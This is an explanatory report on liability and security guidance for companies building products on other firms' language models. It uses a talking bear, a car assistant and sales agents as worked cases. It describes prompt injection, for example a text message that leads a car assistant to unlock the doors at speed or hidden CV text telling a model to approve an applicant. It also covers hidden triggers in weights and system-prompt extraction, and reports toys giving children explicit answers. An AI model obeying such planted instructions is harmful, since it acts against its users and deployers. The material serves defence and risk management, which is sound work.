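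Suppose the model maker had replaced the model in April and the old one would have refused to answer. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after it sold the product. It loses this defence if the defect came from software or a connected service within its control, including updates it has authorised from another company. The toymaker chose the hosted model and made it part of the bear, so it would probably be liable for a change it did not make and may not have noticed. Pinning the model version would have reduced this risk, at least until that version's retirement date.

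The toymaker might have more success if it left the choice of model entirely to the owner, because a manufacturer does not consent to a component merely by making the connection technically possible. But FoloToy let the bear's owners choose from particular models, which looks more like authorising those models.

The family could also sue the model maker, but would have to show that the model itself was defective. That would be difficult if the model was meant for adults, and the maker has a defence if the defect came from the design of the finished product. A hidden trigger in the model would be a much stronger basis for a claim.

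If both companies are liable and the toymaker pays the family, it can seek a share from the model maker under national law. No contract can limit what the family receives, but the liability cap in the model maker's standard terms may limit what the toymaker recovers. The Directive lets manufacturers agree in advance not to seek money from small software companies. This rule does not cover a large model maker, which would have to rely on ordinary contract law.

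### The same bear with open weights

If the toymaker runs an open-weight model on its own servers, it may get less information, because providers of open-source models without systemic risk do not have to supply the Annex XII documentation. The toymaker can, however, examine the weights itself.

The manufacturer may also have nobody to share the cost of compensation with. The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer that builds such software into a product is liable for defects in the software, and its author is not. A model from a university would probably fall under this exclusion.

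It is less clear whether the Directive's open-source exclusion covers models released by companies. The Directive covers even free products if a company supplies them commercially. Alibaba and Mistral give away some weights but also sell access to models, so a claimant could argue that the free release promotes the paid service. The exclusion also requires that the software's source code be open and that anyone may use and modify it. Weights released without training data, or under a licence that shuts out large companies, may not meet that requirement.

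The toymaker also has to keep the software that runs the weights secure. The Directive holds manufacturers liable for damage caused by a lack of updates needed for safety, though it does not oblige them to provide updates. A toymaker that left a known flaw unpatched in its model server, like the one in SGLang, could not argue that the flaw appeared only after the bear went on sale.

### A car assistant

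Suppose a car's assistant unlocks the doors at 110 km/h after misunderstanding a child, and a passenger is hurt. The carmaker cannot claim that its product only supplied information, because the assistant acted through a tool call. A court might well regard unlocking at that speed as an obvious malfunction and presume the car was defective. The missing enforcement layer would also be a fault in the carmaker's own design, so the model maker would have a good defence.

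The result could be the same if a stranger had planted the instruction in a text message that the assistant read aloud. Under the Directive, someone else exploiting a weakness in the product does not reduce a company's liability to the injured person. This rule is stricter than California's AB 316, which lets a defendant argue that another party was at fault.

The AI Act affects cars less directly than toys. Its product list puts vehicle approval laws in a separate part, and most of the Act, including Article 25, does not apply to high-risk systems in the products those laws cover. The EU intends to add similar requirements to vehicle law instead. A carmaker therefore has no right under Article 25 to a written agreement with its model supplier and has to negotiate one. It is still entitled to the Annex XII documentation, because the duty to provide it falls on the model maker.

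Vehicle rules already require carmakers to manage cybersecurity and software updates before they can get a new car model approved. A court could also presume a defect if a carmaker breaks one of these rules and the rule was meant to prevent the injury that occurred. An assistant that only finds restaurants is unlikely to be a safety component, so the Act's ordinary duties apply, such as telling drivers that they are talking to AI.

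Claims normally expire ten years after the car reaches the market. If the carmaker replaces the assistant's model in year eight, the period could restart, but only if the replacement counts as a substantial modification. Where safety rules set no other test, the change must raise or alter the risk and also change the car's performance or purpose in a way the carmaker did not foresee in its original risk assessment. A carmaker that expects to use several models over a car's life should therefore include the replacements in that assessment.

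### When being unable to retrain helps

Being unable to retrain a model is not a defence against an injured person's claim under the Directive, because the claim does not depend on fault. The closest defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge available anywhere. The company's own ignorance is not enough. A toymaker could hardly use this defence for safeguards that weaken in long conversations, because OpenAI has said publicly that this can happen and PIRG has published its toy tests.

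A hidden trigger in a hosted model fits the defence better, though the model maker may have been able to find it. The defence also weakens as detection improves, because it depends on what people could discover for as long as the manufacturer controls the product. For a toy that depends on its maker's server, that period continues for years after the sale.

The toymaker's inability to retrain the model may matter more when the companies split the cost. If national law divides it by fault, the toymaker can argue that only the model maker could have removed a hidden trigger. It can make a similar argument in an ordinary negligence case, where a court asks what a careful company would have done. But a careful toymaker could have chosen another model, shortened the bear's memory or decided not to sell the bear.

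Regulators may also take into account what a company can change. The new ban on systems that create sexual images of people without their consent applies to some general image tools if they lack reasonable safeguards. The Omnibus lists examples of safeguards, including refusal training, safe prompt design, output controls, content filters and ways to report misuse. A company that rents an image model cannot train it to refuse requests, but it can use the other safeguards. These must be reasonable for its particular system and must reliably prevent such images, so being unable to retrain the model would not excuse a weak filter.

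The greatest uncertainty concerns training data. Providers of high-risk systems that use trained models must meet quality standards for the training data, but a company that rents a model cannot check that data. If developing the system involves no training, the standards apply only to the test data. A toymaker could argue that it trained nothing, so only its test data has to meet the standards, but an authority could reply that the bear still depends on a trained model. The Commission has to issue guidelines on these requirements, and until it settles the point, a toymaker cannot be sure that a high-risk toy built on a rented model could comply.

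## Official guidance and public incident records

A court deciding whether a deployer was careful can compare the deployer's conduct with published guidance. The most relevant guidance for a company using another firm's model comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the security non-profit OWASP, the European standards organisation ETSI and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). All of it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

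### Why prompt injection differs from SQL injection

Web developers often mistake prompt injection for a new form of SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by inserting the visitor's entry into a database command. A visitor who enters part of a command instead of an order number may be able to read or change the whole database. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the entry to the database separately, so the database never runs the entry as a command.

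In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, NCSC technical director David C argues that language models have no equivalent of the remedy for SQL injection. A database handles instructions and data differently, while a model only predicts the next token from all the text it is given. Training a model to favour the developer's instructions, or marking outside text as data, makes attacks harder but does not firmly separate instructions from data. He therefore thinks it quite likely that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection.

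He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in other software, but a language model will always be open to such tricks. The deployer should therefore use ordinary code to limit what a successful trick can achieve. If a product cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

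This argument rests on how models work, so a good benchmark score does not refute it. It is less certain as a prediction, because someone may still build a model that processes instructions and data separately. CaMeL already provides part of the protection that a parameterised query does, because the model writes its program before reading any planted text, and that text cannot add steps to the program.

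David C also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, an agent reading a stranger's web form could not search the company's sales records, and a car assistant reading a text message aloud could not unlock the doors.

The rule does not help when the model's answer itself causes the harm. In one of David C's examples, a job applicant hides text in a CV that tells the model to approve them for an interview. The model can give a misleading recommendation without using any tools, so a person has to check it.

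David C advises companies to be wary of filters that only block known phrases and of any product whose seller claims it stops prompt injection. He also recommends logging tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack, and a series of failed calls may reveal one in progress.

### The 2026 OWASP list

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) published a new edition of its list of the ten main risks for language model applications in early August 2026. The table lists the risks in the order given in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* and adds an example of each.

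| Rank | Risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | A stranger plants instructions in a sales lead |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | A shop's assistant reveals another customer's order |
| 3 | Excessive agency | A car assistant can unlock the doors at speed |
| 4 | Supply chain | A company downloads a model from an impostor |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | The weights contain a hidden trigger |
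| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Someone runs up the deployer's bill with endless requests |
| 7 | Misinformation | A chatbot invents a refund rule |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | A user extracts the system prompt |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | An attacker tampers with the index used to find documents |
| 10 | Improper output handling | A browser loads an image address that the model wrote |

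Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's ranking. OWASP attributes it to giving a model too many functions, too many permissions or too much autonomy. It recommends reducing all three, which a deployer can do without changing the model.

For this edition of its top ten, OWASP (2026) compared its experts' ranking with thousands of recorded incidents. Prompt injection would not have made the list by number of incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP attributes this to companies working hard to stop these attacks, which means few successful ones reach a public database.

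That may be right, but the count would also be low if criminals rarely used prompt injection or if victims failed to notice it. Victims probably would not have noticed an attack that used Salesforce's lapsed domain, for example. Security companies also sponsor OWASP's AI project and contribute to its guidance, and they benefit when customers worry about these attacks. Still, OWASP's main advice matches the NCSC's and takes little effort to follow. Both advise deployers to assume that an attack will eventually get past the model, and to restrict what the model can do and where its output can go.

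In September, OWASP also announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation. The standard extends OWASP's advice on agents to cover enforcing rules while an agent runs.

### Who does what under the ETSI standard

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) sets out numbered requirements for each party. ETSI first issued them as a technical specification in April 2025, and David C refers to that version. ETSI adopted the current version as a European Standard on 8 December 2025, the day his article appeared. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting ones.

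A "Developer" in the standard is a company that creates or adapts an AI model or system, and a "System Operator" is one that builds a model or system into its own infrastructure or maintains it. A toymaker is usually both, because it creates the bear's AI system and keeps it running. The company that trained the model is also a Developer. A duty placed on Developers may therefore fall on either company or both, and their contract should specify which.

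The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

| | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| System Operator | Test before deployment, re-run evaluations of released models, limit permissions, keep logs, tell users before updating a model | Analyse the logs, be able to restore a version known to work |
| Developer | Publish hashes of model components, disclose threats it cannot resolve, notify operators of security updates | Share test findings, supply documentation, help operators prepare for model changes |

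The standard requires the System Operator to test the system with the Developer's support, but it does not require the Developer to share its own test findings. A toymaker could therefore follow the standard and still have to find for itself a weakness that the model maker had already measured.

System Operators that choose a poorly documented model must justify the choice in writing and share the justification with users. Few toymakers could meet this requirement today, since several do not make clear which model their toys use. The requirement to announce model updates in advance is also hard to meet without version pinning.

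### NIST's advice on suppliers

NIST is revising its general guidance, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), but the profile for generative AI that it added in July 2024 remains current. The profile covers contracts and supplier failures more thoroughly than the ETSI standard does. Among other things, NIST suggests that a company using another firm's model should:

- negotiate the right to examine the supplier's processes and to hear about serious incidents
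- agree who is liable, including when the model changes over time
- rehearse a plan for incidents that involve the supplier's model
- prepare a fallback, which can be people doing the work by hand
- decide in advance what would justify switching the system off

A small company will rarely get the first two, because most deployers have to accept standard terms, but it can do the other three without asking anyone. NIST also recommends reassessing the risks after connecting a model to a company's documents, or before using it for a purpose the original tests did not cover.

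Many deployers cannot follow some of the recommendations in NIST's profile. For example, NIST suggests retraining a model that performs outside agreed limits or taking it out of service. A company that cannot retrain the model has to improve the software around it, replace it or withdraw the product.

NIST's newer security controls for AI are far from complete. They are overlays, which select controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls for all kinds of computer systems, and adapt them to a particular use. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned uses, including adapting a language model as an assistant and running a single agent. By 20 October 2026, the project had published a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, but it listed no draft for generative AI.

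The project's old name was COSAiS, for "Securing AI Systems". NIST changed it because an executive order of 29 September required US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", so a search for the documents needs to cover both names. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a related draft, is also at an early stage. A preliminary version came out in December 2025 and was open for comment until the end of January. A deployer that wants a checklist now would do better to start with the ETSI standard.

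### What model makers leave to developers

Model makers generally describe their own safeguards as a starting point. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o treats the company's protections as a baseline and makes companies that deploy the model responsible for safeguards that suit their own products, according to *Operator Responsibility for Downstream Deployment Safeguards* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policies. ConductAtlas has medium confidence in this reading and notes that OpenAI's terms of service set out the contractual division of responsibility.

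In its model card for Llama 3.1, Meta advises developers to deploy the model as part of a larger system with extra guardrails, and it publishes guard models for this purpose. Anthropic has asked organisations whose products serve minors to add measures such as age checks, content filters and monitoring.

A model maker can reasonably leave some safeguards to a company that knows its own users. But calling the built-in safeguards a baseline does not help a toymaker decide how strong its own must be unless the model maker also gives figures on how often the built-in ones fail.

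### Five duties side by side

The table shows how far a deployer can carry out each duty alone.

| Duty | What the guidance recommends | Without the model maker's help? | What the model maker would have to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | NIST and ETSI: test the model for its intended use, and again after major changes | Partly | Its own test results and known weaknesses |
| Limit permissions | ETSI, David C and OWASP: allow only the access the task needs | Yes | Nothing |
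| Monitor | NIST, ETSI and David C: watch for unusual behaviour | Mostly | Records that only it holds, and notice of model changes |
| Report | NIST: report incidents as the law requires. ETSI: publish a policy for reporting security flaws | Partly | Help in finding the cause |
| Keep a shut-off | NIST: set criteria for deactivation and prepare a fallback | Yes | Nothing, unless the deployer wants to return to an older hosted model |

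Of the deployer's duties, limiting permissions depends least on the model maker and protects most against prompt injection. It is much less useful for a talking toy, whose maker relies more on testing and therefore on what the model maker will disclose. Monitoring depends on who holds the records, which for Grok in a Tesla is mainly xAI.

### How incident records name the companies

NIST also suggests checking suppliers against public databases of incidents and vulnerabilities. The OECD runs a monitor that gathers news reports about AI. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a hazard. NIST's profile uses almost the same definition of an incident and explicitly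 includes psychological harm.

The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, accepts reports from the public, which its editors review. It covers alleged harm and near harm, so its definition of an incident is broader than the OECD's. When PIRG tested the toy Kumma, the testers were adults, so the toy's explicit answers harmed no child. Under the OECD's definitions, the tests revealed a hazard, while the AI Incident Database could count them as near harm. The same applies to SalesBleed, which researchers demonstrated without any known theft.

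The AI Incident Database has separate fields for the alleged developer and the alleged deployer. These would be xAI and Tesla for the Tesla complaint, and OpenAI and FoloToy for Kumma with its default model. The developer field would be hard to fill for Alilo's rabbit, since OpenAI itself had to investigate whether the toy was using its model.

The OECD entry on the Tesla complaint refers to "Tesla's Grok" and never mentions xAI, so a reader could easily conclude that Tesla trained the model. A company checking xAI's record before renting Grok would miss this entry if it searched only for "xAI".

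AI wrote the entry's summary and its explanation of why the event counts as an incident. The summary says that Grok "reportedly" asked for nude photos, but the explanation treats the unrecorded remark as established and concludes that it directly caused harm. The explanation also mentions that the adult setting was off but omits that the children's mode was off too, which matters when deciding whether the model, the wrapper or the settings failed. The OECD warns that the monitor's contents do not represent its official views.

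### Why incident counts are a poor measure of safety

Databases that rely on the press record the failures journalists hear about and choose to report. NIST notes that database organisers decide case by case what to include, and that some base the decision on the amount of media coverage. A strange remark by a famous carmaker's assistant is therefore more likely to appear than a data leak that a small company settles quietly.

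The databases also don't record how often people use each product. The expected number of entries is roughly N × p × c, where N is the number of conversations, p is the chance that a conversation goes wrong, and c is the chance that a failure reaches the database. A deployer wants to know p, but can't estimate it from the number of entries without also knowing N and c.

Suppose one in 500 failures reaches the database for each of these invented toys:

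| | Popular toy | Obscure toy |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Chance of failure | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Failures | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected entries | 2 | 2 |

The obscure toy is 100 times as likely to fail, yet both toys have the same record. An empty record is therefore weak evidence that a product is safe, especially if few people own it. A rising count is just as hard to interpret, because it can result from worse products, more sales or more interest from reporters.

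The databases still help deployers find kinds of failure to test for. A carmaker that reads the Tesla entry learns to check what its assistant says to children when the children's mode is off. To estimate how often such failures happen, a deployer would need figures that toymakers, carmakers and model makers hold, such as the number of conversations and complaints. Complaint counts would still miss failures that a small child didn't mention to anyone.

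### Which reports are compulsory

In 2024, NIST wrote that no formal channels existed for reporting AI incidents. Some places now have them, and several older laws require reports whether or not AI was involved. NIST gives two American examples, which cover health data breaches and automated vehicle crashes. The table lists other reporting duties that could apply to the products described here.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | First deadline |
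|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, since 11 September 2026 | Manufacturer of a connected product | A flaw that attackers are exploiting, or a severe security incident | 24 hours |
| EU General Product Safety Regulation | Manufacturer | An accident in which its product killed or seriously harmed someone | Without undue delay |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | The company that controls the data | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours |
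| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider of the system | A serious incident | Usually 15 days, once the high-risk rules apply |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Model maker | A serious incident | Without undue delay |
| US Consumer Product Safety Act | Manufacturer, importer, distributor or retailer | A defect that could create a substantial hazard | 24 hours |

If criminals stole customers' details through a sales agent, the company using the agent would normally have to tell its European data protection authority. Salesforce, which processes the data on that company's behalf, would have to alert the company first. The deadline for reporting to the authority is short for a company that needs another firm's logs to work out what happened. NIST suggests including incident response times in the supplier's contract.

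The duties cover harmful speech poorly. Kumma's explicit answers involved no attacker, stolen data or injury, so they probably would not trigger any of FoloToy's European duties. In the United States, someone could argue that a toy explaining how to light a match has a hazardous defect, but Congress wrote the product safety law with physical dangers in mind. Probably no row of the table would cover an event like the one in the Toronto Tesla.

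Authorities also keep many of these reports confidential, so public databases will continue to depend largely on journalists, campaigners and parents who film incidents on their dashboards.
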